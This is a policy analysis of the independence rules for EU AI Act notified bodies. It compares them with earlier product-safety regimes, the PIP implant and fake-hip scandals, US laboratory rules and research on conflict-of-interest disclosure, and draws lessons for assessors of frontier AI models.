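Paragraph 5 begins by prohibiting the body, its top-level management and the staff responsible for assessments from being directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and from representing companies that are. The prohibition covers all high-risk systems, including those the body does not assess. If the Dutch company itself supplied training images for B's face-recognition system, it would probably be directly involved in development. It would then have to give up the data business before applying, even if it promised never to assess B. Under the US procedure,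 a contracting officer might have accepted a second evaluator or a set of fixed tests instead.

A general-purpose language model is not in itself a high-risk AI system, so selling data for one may fall outside the prohibition. Whether "directly" covers a supplier further down the chain is open to dispute. The paragraph also sets no waiting period for people who change jobs, so an engineer who left A last month could assess A's system today without breaching the prohibition.

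The ban on "use" is odd if taken literally. Annex III covers employment, so software that sorts job applications may be a high-risk system. The exception in paragraph 4 covers only systems that the body has assessed, so a notified body could use a face scanner it had certified but not a recruitment tool it had never examined. A sensible authority is unlikely to apply the text this way, but a drafter could avoid the question by limiting the ban to use that affects the body's judgement.

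The next sentence is broader, forbidding any activity that "might conflict" with independent judgement or integrity in the assessments for which the body is notified. The paragraph then adds that this "shall, in particular, apply to consultancy services". Lawyers could read those words in two ways.

On a strict reading, all consultancy conflicts with independence, so a notified body may not offer any AI consultancy. This reading is supported by the drafters' specific mention of consultancy, and a complete ban is easy to supervise because an authority only has to check whether the body sells advice. On a narrower reading, the word "this" refers back to activities that might conflict with the body's assessments. Consultancy is then an example that needs particular attention, and the body may still give advice unrelated to the work for which it is notified.

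The narrower reading fits the grammar better. If the EU had wanted to ban all consultancy, it could have listed it with design and marketing in the flat prohibition. But the two readings may differ less in practice than they seem to, because the rule covers any activity that "might" conflict. The examples below assume a body notified for face recognition.

| Advice the body sells | Likely result on the narrower reading |
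|---|---|
| Helping A redesign the face-recognition system that the body will assess | Forbidden, both as design work and as a conflict |
| Preparing B's technical documentation for another notified body | Probably forbidden, because B is a competitor of A, a possible client |
| Helping a bank design a high-risk credit-scoring system | Probably forbidden as direct involvement in design, even though the body does not assess such systems |
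| Advising a hospital on a scheduling tool that is not high-risk | Probably allowed, if the hospital has no interest in a system under assessment |
| Teaching an open course on the AI Act | Probably allowed, if it does not turn into advice on one client's product |

The strict reading would forbid at least the first four. The Commission's planned guidelines on the designation of conformity assessment bodies would be a good place to settle the question. Until then, two national authorities could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same firm.

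Existing assessors face this question in practice. The page *EU AI Act* from DEKRA, a large German testing and certification group, offers support through every stage of compliance for biometric AI, starting with training. This offer need not breach paragraph 5, because general training is very different from telling a client how to build its product, and a group with many companies can divide the work among them. But it shows why an authority would want to know exactly what a body means by support and which company in the group provides it.

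### Sister companies and ISO/IEC 17065

The data seller's Dutch subsidiary sells no data, and neither do its managers and assessors, because the parent does that. Read literally, the flat prohibition in Article 31, paragraph 5 does not cover the parent, and would not cover a sister company that advised A on how to pass. Paragraph 7 extends the duty of confidentiality to subsidiaries, subcontractors and "any associated body", which suggests that the drafters knew how to include related firms but did not do so in paragraph 5.

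Dividing a group on paper may still not be enough. Paragraph 4 requires the body to be independent of B, which a subsidiary will find difficult to show if its parent depends on B. Paragraph 6 requires the body to safeguard its impartiality as an organisation. These are general duties, so the authority has to judge whether a particular separation is good enough.

ISO/IEC 17065 defines consultancy more precisely. In the 2012 edition, which Jacobs and colleagues cite, it means taking part in designing, making, installing, maintaining or distributing a product that the body certifies or will certify. The standard applies the same idea to services and processes. The certification body may not offer consultancy to its clients, and neither may any other part of the same legal entity or any company under its control. The certification body may still explain its findings and clarify requirements.

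The standard treats a separate company that the body does not control, such as a parent or sister company, more leniently. It may sell consultancy if this does not compromise the body's impartiality. The body's managers and the people who review and decide on certificates may not take part in that consultancy, and the consultancy's staff may not take part in managing the body or in its decisions. The two may not market their services as linked, and the body may not suggest that hiring a particular consultant would make certification easier or cheaper. Someone who has advised on a product must wait, often for two years, before reviewing it or deciding on its certificate.

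In the data seller's case, the standard would let the parent keep its contract with B if the Dutch company's managers and decision-makers took no part in it and the authority accepted that the contract didn't compromise the certificates. This resembles the firewall in US procurement and has the same weakness. A manager at the Dutch company who has never met anyone from the data business could still lose the parent its biggest customer by refusing B a certificate.

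Meeting the standard may also not be enough under the AI Act. The standard bans consultancy for the body's own clients and defines consultancy in terms of the products being certified. Article 31 bans design work on any high-risk AI system, as well as any activity that might conflict with the body's judgement. The presumption in Article 32 helps a body only where the standard covers the Act's requirements, so an authority that preferred the strict reading could still demand more. A rule for frontier models would be safest if it stated whether the limits apply to the legal entity or to the whole corporate group.

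### Written procedures, secrecy and competence

Paragraph 6 requires a notified body to document and implement a structure and procedures that safeguard its impartiality, and to apply them to its whole organisation, its staff and its assessments. It does not list the procedures, but a good set would probably include a register of staff interests, a rule about who steps aside, and a decision-maker who did not do the assessment. Because the body must implement its policy as well as document it, the authority can compare the policy with what happened in real cases, which is easier than finding out whether an assessor felt loyal to a client.

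Paragraph 7 requires staff to keep secret everything they learn in their assessment work, except when the law requires disclosure or when they deal with the notifying authorities of the state where they do the work. METR and similar assessors mainly produce public reports, whereas a notified body issues or refuses a certificate, and outsiders see little of its reasoning. Secrecy protects a company's legitimate trade secrets and makes it easier for the assessor to demand full access. But it also removes a check on the assessor, because other experts can't read a weak report and criticise it. A rule for frontier models that adopted paragraph 7 unchanged could make assessment less open than it is today.

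Article 31(8) requires a notified body to take account of a provider's size, sector and structure, and the complexity of its system. Under Article 34, the body must also avoid unnecessary burdens, especially for small companies, without being less rigorous. Article 31(9) requires the body to have liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability.

Paragraphs 10 and 11 require the body to have professional integrity and competence in the specific field, whether it does the work itself or hires others. It must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI, and it must know enough to judge the work of outside experts. A small nonprofit with a few excellent testers might therefore meet every independence requirement and still not qualify. Paragraph 12 requires bodies to take part in a coordination group and keep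 up with standards.

### Subsidiaries and subcontractors

Under Article 33, a notified body may give specific tasks to a subcontractor or subsidiary, but it remains responsible for the work. It must make sure that the subcontractor or subsidiary meets the requirements of Article 31, and must inform the notifying authority. For five years after a subcontract ends, it must keep documents on the subcontractor's qualifications and work available to the authority. If the Dutch company hired a laboratory to run its face-recognition tests, the laboratory would also have to be independent of A and B. The proposed US rules would not automatically have required a commercial subcontractor to report new conflicts.

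Article 33 also allows a notified body to subcontract only with the provider's agreement. A provider might refuse for a good reason, such as protecting its trade secrets from another company, but it could also refuse in order to keep out a laboratory with a reputation for finding faults. The Act does not require it to give reasons. The article requires a public list of the body's subsidiaries but not of its subcontractors, so outsiders may never learn who did the tests.

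### Supervision, suspension and withdrawal

Once the Dutch company is designated, it must update its documentation whenever relevant changes occur, so that the authority can check that it still meets Article 31. Suppose B's share of the parent's income rises from a third to two thirds. The Dutch company would have a standing obligation to tell its authority if it considered the change relevant, whereas the US contracting officer would learn of it only if the contract required the contractor to report it. The Dutch company must also give the authority all relevant documentation on request, including documents from the providers it assesses.

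Article 30 provides for regular monitoring, but the Act does not set its frequency. An authority with few staff could go a long time between checks, and would then depend on the notified body's own updates or on complaints.

Article 36 requires the authority to investigate without delay if it has sufficient reason to think that the body no longer meets Article 31 or is failing in its duties. The authority must tell the body what the objections are and let it respond. If the authority then finds a failure, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is, and immediately inform the Commission and the other member states. The authority must also make the body suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued.

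Properly issued certificates need separate treatment because the companies that hold them may have done nothing wrong. The main time limits are as follows.

| Event | What follows |
|---|---|
| The body plans to close its assessment business | It tells the authority and its clients at least one year ahead. Certificates can last nine months after closure if another body agrees in writing to take them over. |
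| The authority restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation | The body informs its clients within 10 days. The authority reports its findings to the Commission and the other states within three months of notifying them of the change. |
| Suspension or restriction | Certificates stay valid if the authority confirms within one month that they pose no risk and gives a timetable for fixing the problem. They can also stay valid if the authority confirms that the body will issue no relevant certificates meanwhile and someone can monitor the old ones. If the body can't, the client has three months to confirm a temporary replacement. |
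| Withdrawal | Certificates last nine months if the client's national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another body takes immediate responsibility. The new body must finish its assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. |

After a withdrawal, the client's national authority can extend the certificates by three months at a time, up to 12 months in total. But the arrangement works only if another notified body has the staff and the right designation. If only two bodies could assess face-recognition systems, removing one might force its clients to take safe products off the market while they waited for the other. An authority that foresaw this would be reluctant to withdraw the designation of even a badly conflicted body. The shortage of qualified assessors could therefore incline European officials to tolerate conflicts after they admit a body, as it inclines US officials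 to tolerate them before they award a contract.

Under Article 37, the Commission investigates cases where there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence or its continued compliance with Article 31, and the national authority must provide relevant information on request. If the Commission finds that the body no longer qualifies, it asks the member state to correct the problem. If the state does nothing, the Commission may suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation through a procedure that involves a committee of the member states. This helps protect against a government that wants to shelter a local company, but it is not quick, because the state first gets a chance to act and the Act sets no deadline for the Commission's investigation.

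### Designations by late 2026

It is uncertain how many bodies have an AI Act designation in late 2026 and how many states have made one. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 35* describes the Commission's duty to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies with their identification numbers. That list, not a company's press release, is the evidence that a body may act as a notified body.

Article 30 allows a body to act as a notified body only after a national authority has notified it and the objection period has passed. Press releases about accreditation can mislead because accreditation sounds like final approval. The Dutch accreditation council accredited DEKRA for biometric AI systems, and DEKRA called itself the first laboratory with accreditation under the Act. Biometric Update's *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reported DEKRA's claim to be the first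 officially authorised organisation for this work. On 24 March BSI (2026), a British standards and certification company, announced a temporary accreditation from the same council. Neither accreditation is a notification, but both support an application and shorten the objection period from two months to two weeks.

Governments were supposed to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule one week before that deadline. The Future of Life Institute keeps an overview of designated authorities, which it updated on 17 June 2026 and calls a work in progress. Even an independent body has nobody to apply to if its country lacks a working notifying authority.

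The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems on the Annex III list, including biometrics, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The recitals attribute the delay to late standards and late national arrangements, including those for conformity assessment. The Omnibus did not postpone the rules on notified bodies. Article 31 has applied since 2 August 2025, so an authority can admit and supervise bodies now, more than a year before A or B needs a certificate.

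The delay gives authorities time to examine applicants properly and assessors time to hire staff and drop conflicting business. It also weakens the commercial reason to drop that business early. A firm that gives up consultancy in 2026 loses that income immediately, but may not earn much from mandatory assessments until late 2027. If the harmonised standards are ready by then, many biometric providers could choose to assess themselves, and the firm might earn too little from assessments to replace its consultancy income.

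According to the Omnibus recitals, bodies that already assess other products may temporarily assess AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028. The duties for AI in those products begin about six months later. A body that waits until the last day to apply would need its new designation within those six months, and the Omnibus is unclear about what the body may do while its application is pending.

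## How earlier product-safety regimes set the same rules, and where they failed

Article 31 adapts rules the EU has long applied to assessors of toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices, so some of its weaknesses are already known. In the best-known failure, a notified body repeatedly approved a manufacturer whose breast implants were given to hundreds of thousands of women. The courts faulted the body for carelessness, not for a forbidden tie to the manufacturer.

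### From the New Approach to Article 31

In 1985 the European Community stopped trying to write detailed technical rules for every product and adopted the New Approach. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen describe how it works in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*. Legislators set only the essential safety requirements, and European standards organisations fill in the technical detail. The CE marking gives a product access to the whole European market. Manufacturers may put it on low-risk products without any outside check, but for riskier products they must first hire a notified body, usually a private company. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen argue that the main aim was to let goods move freely across borders and that safety came second. That helps explain why the system relies on assessors paid by manufacturers.

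The AI Act's procedure is based on a template, *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008). Legislators copy the template's model articles into new laws, sometimes with changes, but the template itself does not bind assessors directly. Article R17 bars an assessor, its top managers and the staff who carry out assessments from being the "designer, manufacturer, supplier, installer, purchaser, owner, user or maintainer" of a product under assessment.

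Compared with R17, the AI Act's Article 31 is stricter on some points and looser on others.

| Subject | Article R17 (2008) | Article 31 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of whom | The organisation or product it assesses | The provider, other operators with an economic interest in the system, and the provider's competitors |
| Bodies that belong to an industry association | May qualify if they demonstrate their independence | No special provision |
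| Forbidden roles | The list from designer to maintainer | No list |
| Forbidden work | Direct involvement in designing, making, marketing, installing, using or maintaining the products it assesses | Direct involvement in designing, developing, marketing or using any high-risk AI system |
| Consultancy | Forbidden where it may conflict with independent judgement | Almost the same wording |
| Financial pressure | The body and its staff must be free from it | No equivalent |
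| Pay of managers and assessors | Must not depend on the number or results of assessments | No equivalent |
| Impartiality procedures | Impartiality "shall be guaranteed" | The body must document and implement procedures |

The broader ban on design work is the biggest change. R17's ban covers only products the body itself assesses, so a body could help design one kind of machine and certify another.

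The omissions are harder to explain. If the data seller's Dutch subsidiary paid its manager a bonus for every certificate, it would clearly break R17, but Article 31 has no equivalent rule. A notifying authority could still object because the body must safeguard its impartiality, though it would have to argue that the bonus threatened that impartiality. A rule for frontier models could restore the wording of R17.

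Like Article 31, R17 sets no limit on shares in the manufacturer. The word "owner" in R17 means the owner of the product, such as a factory that has bought the machine. The template may change. Jacobs and colleagues report that the Commission included a revision of the wider framework in its 2026 work programme, though it had published no specific proposal when they wrote.

### What PIP did and what TÜV Rheinland checked

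Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company founded in 1991, sold silicone breast implants around the world. Its approved design specified a medical gel from NuSil, but PIP filled many of the implants with a much cheaper industrial gel to save money. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen date the decision to around 2000, while the French criminal investigation found that PIP used the industrial gel from October 2002. PIP mixed the two kinds of implant at random, so a woman could find out which gel she had only by having her implants removed.

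France's medical safety agency inspected the factory in March 2010 and discovered the substitution. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and the courts eventually convicted its managers of fraud. Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries had received PIP implants, about 47,000 of them in the UK, according to estimates in Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*. *Prothèses PIP la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès*, in the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, puts the number in France at about 30,000, of whom more than 18,000 had their implants removed.

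PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, gives the dates. TÜV approved PIP's quality management system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. In March 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also certified the implant's design. Auditors from a sister company, TÜV Rheinland France, carried out the audits or took part in them.

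EU law at the time, the Medical Devices Directive of 1993, required TÜV to inspect PIP's quality system, examine the design file, and keep checking that PIP followed the system it had described. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen count eight assessments at the factory between 1998 and 2008. TÜV announced every visit in advance and never physically examined an implant. (Le Quotidien du Médecin counts 13 checks over a longer period, from October 1997 to January 2010.) TÜV found no breach of the rules in any of these checks.

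Accounts differ on how much of the evidence TÜV saw. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that TÜV never audited PIP's business records, and that PIP falsified invoices to make its purchases of medical gel look normal. According to the French ruling, however, TÜV's auditors did check the purchasing department, where PIP had deleted its purchases of industrial gel from the computer records but left the entries for NuSil unchanged. Those entries showed that PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the implants. The auditors visited in November of that year. Comparing the purchases with the production figures would have shown that the implants must contain something else.

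An unannounced visit would probably also have exposed the fraud. The French courts found that PIP's employees hid the industrial gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. The German appeal court held that TÜV owed her no duty, because the assessment's purpose was to let the manufacturer sell its products. On further appeal, Germany's highest civil court asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive required.

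The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But a body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices. Under the ruling, national law determines when a careless body must pay compensation.

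Schmitt still lost in June 2017, when the German court found nothing in her submissions to show that TÜV knew or should have known about the fraud before she received her implants. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen point out a difficulty with this standard. An assessor must investigate more thoroughly once it has evidence of a problem, but it is very unlikely to find evidence of fraud through announced visits alone, so an assessor that checks less is less likely to have to investigate further.

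In France, the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015, but the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018. Meanwhile, the Toulon court had held TÜV liable in a second case with more than 20,000 claimants, and this time the Aix court upheld the judgment. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that the court accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional €3,000 each for anxiety. The court rejected the claims of 6,205 others whose documents did not prove that they had the model TÜV had certified.

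Three months later the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found TÜV at fault, for failing to supervise PIP's quality system properly. It limited TÜV's liability to the period from 1 September 2006 to 6 April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP le certificateur TÜV à nouveau condamné*. TÜV's lawyer said the decision contradicted both the EU judgment and a January 2021 ruling by the Versailles appeal court.

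In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the Aix court's finding that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. But it quashed the damages award because the Aix court had contradicted itself. That court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although it had dated the fraud to late 2002 and the missed warning to November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent the question of damages to the appeal court in Lyon.

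Compensation has been slow and modest. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that 13 women won an average of €16,555 each, nearly 13 years after the fraud was discovered. A notified body's liability insurance may eventually help victims, but the remote threat of liability probably does little to make an auditor more careful during a visit.

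### Lack of independence or shallow inspection

The evidence points mainly to shallow inspection. The 1993 directive already required notified bodies to be independent, and TÜV did not design, make or sell breast implants. The claimants did argue that the appeal court should have checked whether TÜV Rheinland France, which was not itself a notified body, had the competence and independence to do the audits. The Cour de cassation rejected this argument because the appeal court had found that the company was acting as a lawful subcontractor.

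TÜV Rheinland denies that it did too little. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company says its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. It adds that PIP also deceived the health authorities and that the criminal courts found TÜV to be a victim of PIP's fraud. In its appeal, it argued that PIP's implants ruptured about as often as those of other manufacturers between 2002 and 2007, so the figures gave it no reason for alarm. It also argued that comparing PIP's purchases with its production would have been complicated because PIP bought many materials for many products and held stocks from earlier years.

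These points are reasonable for an ordinary year, but in 2004 the company bought none of its main ingredient and still made thousands of implants. An auditor did not need to fully reconcile the stocks to ask why. The French court added that a simple question to NuSil about its deliveries would have settled the matter. Even if the auditor was a victim of the fraud, it could still have been careless in failing to notice it.

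Commercial pressure may also have contributed. PIP chose TÜV, paid it and could have moved to a competitor, so TÜV had a reason to avoid unwelcome visits that the law did not require. None of the rulings shows that this motive affected the audits. If it did, a ban on shareholdings or consultancy would not have helped, because the pressure would have come from the ordinary assessment fee.

This suggests that legislators should set minimum inspection duties for frontier models alongside the independence rule, because an assessor with no ties to a developer can still accept the developer's documents at face value. The equivalent of counting the gel might be to compare, at short notice, a developer's computing records with the list of training runs it has disclosed.

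### The fictitious hip implant

Stronger evidence about commercial pressure came in 2012, when reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as representatives of a Chinese device manufacturer. They invented a metal-on-metal hip implant, based on a device that its makers had recalled for safety reasons, and took it to 14 notified bodies in five countries. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), a press release from the journal's publisher, describes what happened.

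The undercover reporters' file on the hip implant stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. Notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic still provisionally approved the implant, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. Only a few of the 14 bodies said they would insist on a clinical study. An official at ITC, a Czech notified body, told the reporters that it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients. When questioned later, ITC said it had acted "in full accordance with the law".

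The reporters also found notified bodies competing on price, speed and the promised chance of success. Quotations for a certificate ranged from €2,750 to €50,000. A Hungarian body said that its clients rarely, if ever, failed. According to Newcastle University's summary, one body varied its fee depending on whether the product passed. Such a fee would give the body an obvious incentive to approve the product, but R17's rule on pay covers only the body's managers and assessors, not the price it charges the client. A drafter who copies the rule should extend it to fees.

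Some of the offers were for consultancy, which was banned. EVPU, a Slovak body, said it was willing to "cross the line" and give advice on the application. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) recounts that the reporters met salesmen in Seoul for a firm whose president called it the "exclusive partner" of a Czech notified body. The press release describes three legally separate Korean companies under one umbrella organisation. One did a notified body's work in Asia and had certified over 1,000 products, while the other two sold advice on getting products approved. Article 31 leaves this corporate-group problem to the notifying authority.

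The reporters approached 14 of more than 70 notified bodies. A provisional approval or a sales pitch is not a certificate, so some of these bodies might have rejected the hip later. But the findings involved more than one firm, and Lenzer (2018) reports a similar result from a later investigation, in which a Dutch journalist convinced notified bodies that netting from a bag of mandarin oranges was surgical mesh.

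### Unannounced audits and Annex VII

According to *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety*, the Commission responded to the implant scandal with two documents in 2013. One introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states join the national authority when it examines a notified body. This makes it harder for a government to be lenient with a local notified body. The other document recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years.

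The 2017 Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) made unannounced inspections compulsory but requires only one every five years. Inspectors must take samples of the certified products on these visits, and notified bodies must also check that the quantity of raw materials matches the number of finished products. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen observe that the regulation contains every duty Schmitt had claimed TÜV already owed. They add that this could suggest the old law did not impose those duties.

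Annex VII of the regulation rewrote the independence rules and made them much more detailed than those later set by Article 31 of the AI Act. A notified body may not sell consultancy on the devices or processes under assessment to the manufacturer, its authorised representative, a supplier or a commercial competitor. It also may not be linked to an organisation that sells such consultancy, so the Korean arrangement would be very hard to defend. General training is still allowed if it isn't specific to one client.

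The annex also bars anyone who used to work for a manufacturer, or advised it, from taking part in assessing that manufacturer or its group for three years. Top managers must publish declarations of interest. The pay of managers, assessors and subcontractors may not depend on the results of assessments. Unlike R17, this pay rule does not mention the number of assessments, so it does not expressly forbid a bonus for working quickly.

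Annex VII is a better starting point for frontier AI legislation than Article 31 of the AI Act because it covers several points that the Act leaves open, including how long a former employee must wait and what happens when a sister company gives the advice. However, it does not change who pays or cap the share of a notified body's income that may come from one client.

### Fewer assessors and longer queues

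The reforms left fewer notified bodies to carry out assessments. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* reports that closer scrutiny after the hip investigation reduced the number of notified bodies under the old directive from 75 to 58 over several years. Every body that wanted to work under the new regulation then had to apply again. Authorities designated the first, BSI, in January 2019, and had designated only 11 by February 2020, three months before the regulation was due to apply.

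The consultancy ban does not explain the whole drop. The regulation also demanded more expertise and better procedures, some small bodies probably lost interest, and the authorities took a long time to process applications. The number had recovered to about 50 by 2025. The available figures do not separate the bodies that left because of independence rules from those that lacked the staff.

The Commission told legislators in January 2023 that notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. Certification commonly took more than a year. The EU had already postponed the regulation from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. Manufacturers with certificates under the old directive originally had until May 2024 to replace them, but in 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the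 end of 2028 for the rest, subject to conditions. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes the repeated extensions to a lack of capacity at notified bodies. The shortage therefore also reduced safety, because devices stayed on the market for years on the strength of assessments under the weaker rules.

Supervision became lighter too. National authorities originally had to fully reassess each notified body three years after its designation. According to Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time*, the Commission proposed doing this after five years instead, and every five years after that. The change, which became law in 2023, gave notified bodies more time for their clients but made checks on the bodies themselves less frequent.

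On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader revision in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) explains that the proposal would abolish the five-year limit on certificates and have notified bodies carry out periodic reviews based on risk. Manufacturers could rely more easily on clinical data from equivalent devices and on non-clinical evidence. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) says the proposal would also set time limits for completing assessments. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* adds that some devices would move to a lower risk class.

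Dropping the five-year limit is less worrying than setting a deadline for the assessor. TÜV renewed PIP's approval three times without noticing anything wrong, so renewal offers little protection if nobody compares the records. A deadline could leave a careful assessor with too little time if the manufacturer supplies information slowly. That risk depends largely on whether the deadline is paused while the assessor waits for answers.

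The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to the proposal. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported in March that it was still going through Parliament. That same month, Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) gave summer 2026 as the expected adoption date. The firm also describes separate draft rules, dated 12 December 2025, on notified bodies' quality management and assessment procedures. The Commission can adopt such rules without passing a new law through Parliament.

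### Standing rules in the United States

The EU and the US both use structural independence rules and contract-by-contract conflict checks. Which one applies depends more on whether the government is buying or regulating than on the jurisdiction. EU financial rules require institutions buying services to consider whether a bidder has conflicting interests that could harm its work. US regulators set standing conditions for the private laboratories they rely on to keep unsafe products off the market.

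The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, requires employers to use certain equipment, much of it electrical, that a nationally recognized testing laboratory, such as UL, has tested and certified. A laboratory applies to OSHA for recognition, and OSHA publishes its preliminary finding for public comment. Initial recognition lasts five years, but OSHA can revoke it if the laboratory no longer qualifies.

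To qualify, a laboratory must be "completely independent" of the manufacturers and vendors of the equipment it tests, and of the employers who have to use it. Independence from employers matters because they may want a cheap machine approved. "Completely" cannot be literal, since manufacturers pay these laboratories for their tests, and the regulation does not list forbidden activities. This leaves a good deal to the agency's judgement.

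The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has a more permissive rule for children's products. A 2008 law requires manufacturers to send many of these products to a laboratory that the CPSC has accepted. The manufacturer may own the laboratory, but it must then meet the CPSC's extra conditions for "firewalled" laboratories.

The CPSC's regulations define ownership and control precisely. A laboratory needs firewalled status if a manufacturer whose products it would test owns at least 10% of it, directly or indirectly, or if the two have the same parent company. The same applies if the manufacturer can appoint most of the laboratory's board, can hire or dismiss its staff or set their pay, or has a contract that limits the laboratory's work for other customers. Under this test, if a frontier developer owned 12% of a testing firm, the extra conditions would apply without the case-by-case judgement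 that Article 31 requires.

Before accepting a firewalled laboratory, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must find that the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory needs procedures that protect its results from undue influence by the manufacturer or anyone else. It must notify the CPSC immediately of any attempt to hide test results or influence them improperly, and its staff must be able to report such attempts to the CPSC in confidence. The CPSC can withdraw its acceptance if a manufacturer has exerted undue influence.

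A developer's own testing unit could never qualify under OSHA's rule, but it might under the CPSC's. The CPSC's approach has an advantage where most skilled testers already work for developers. But even with a firewall, the developer still decides the unit's budget, and employees have to be brave enough to use the confidential channel. The arrangement is also safer for toys than it would be for frontier models, because another laboratory can buy the same toy in a shop and measure the lead in its paint, whereas an outsider can't repeat a test on an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

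## Deciding which outside work and financial ties to forbid

A legislator who wants independent assessors for frontier models must first decide which ties to developers those assessors may keep. The table lists rules roughly from mildest to strictest, and a law can combine several of them.

| Rule | Route to capture that it closes or narrows | What it leaves open | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
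| Disclose all ties | Secret ties of any kind | Every tie that the assessor discloses | Almost none |
| Use separate teams for advice and assessment | Staff judging their own advice | The firm's wish to keep its consulting income | Low, though assessors learn less from colleagues |
| Don't advise the developer under assessment | Consulting income from that developer | Income from its rivals | Moderate, because the firm loses one way of learning how the developer works |
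| Don't advise anyone in the industry | Consulting income from developers and their rivals | Assessment fees | High, because firms that do both must choose |
| Hold no shares | Ownership | Fees, friendships and job prospects | Moderate to high, because many experts hold shares in a former employer |
| Wait before changing sides | Loyalty to a past employer and hopes of a future one | Moves after the period ends | High where knowledge dates quickly |

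All of these rules let the developer pay for the assessment, and none gives the assessor a right to see the model.

### How disclosure changes advice

Disclosure is inexpensive, and in *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah call its ubiquity the "one striking constant" in policies on conflicts of interest. Readers who know about an adviser's tie are supposed to discount the advice. But they can correct for a bias only if they can judge its size, and disclosure may also change how the adviser behaves.

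Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The 147 student participants were either advisers or estimators. Advisers closely examined six jars, which held $18.16 on average, and suggested a value for each. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The experimenters told estimators about this incentive in only one of those two groups, in large bold type under the suggestion.

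| Average result | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated most when the estimator knew about the conflict. Their suggestions were then $7.10 above their own private estimates, compared with $3.32 when the conflict was hidden. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel freer to mislead people who have been warned, and may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. Warned estimators discounted the suggestions by about $2.50 more, but the suggestions were $4 higher. They made larger errors and earned less, though the drop in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

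The jars were an imperfect test because participants tended to underestimate how much money they held, so inflated advice often moved guesses closer to the true amount. With a disclosed conflict, the average guess was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were further off. Cain's second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, so advisers had a reputation to protect. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 without a conflict, $236,000 with a hidden one and $255,000 with a disclosed one, and Cain reports similar effects on earnings.

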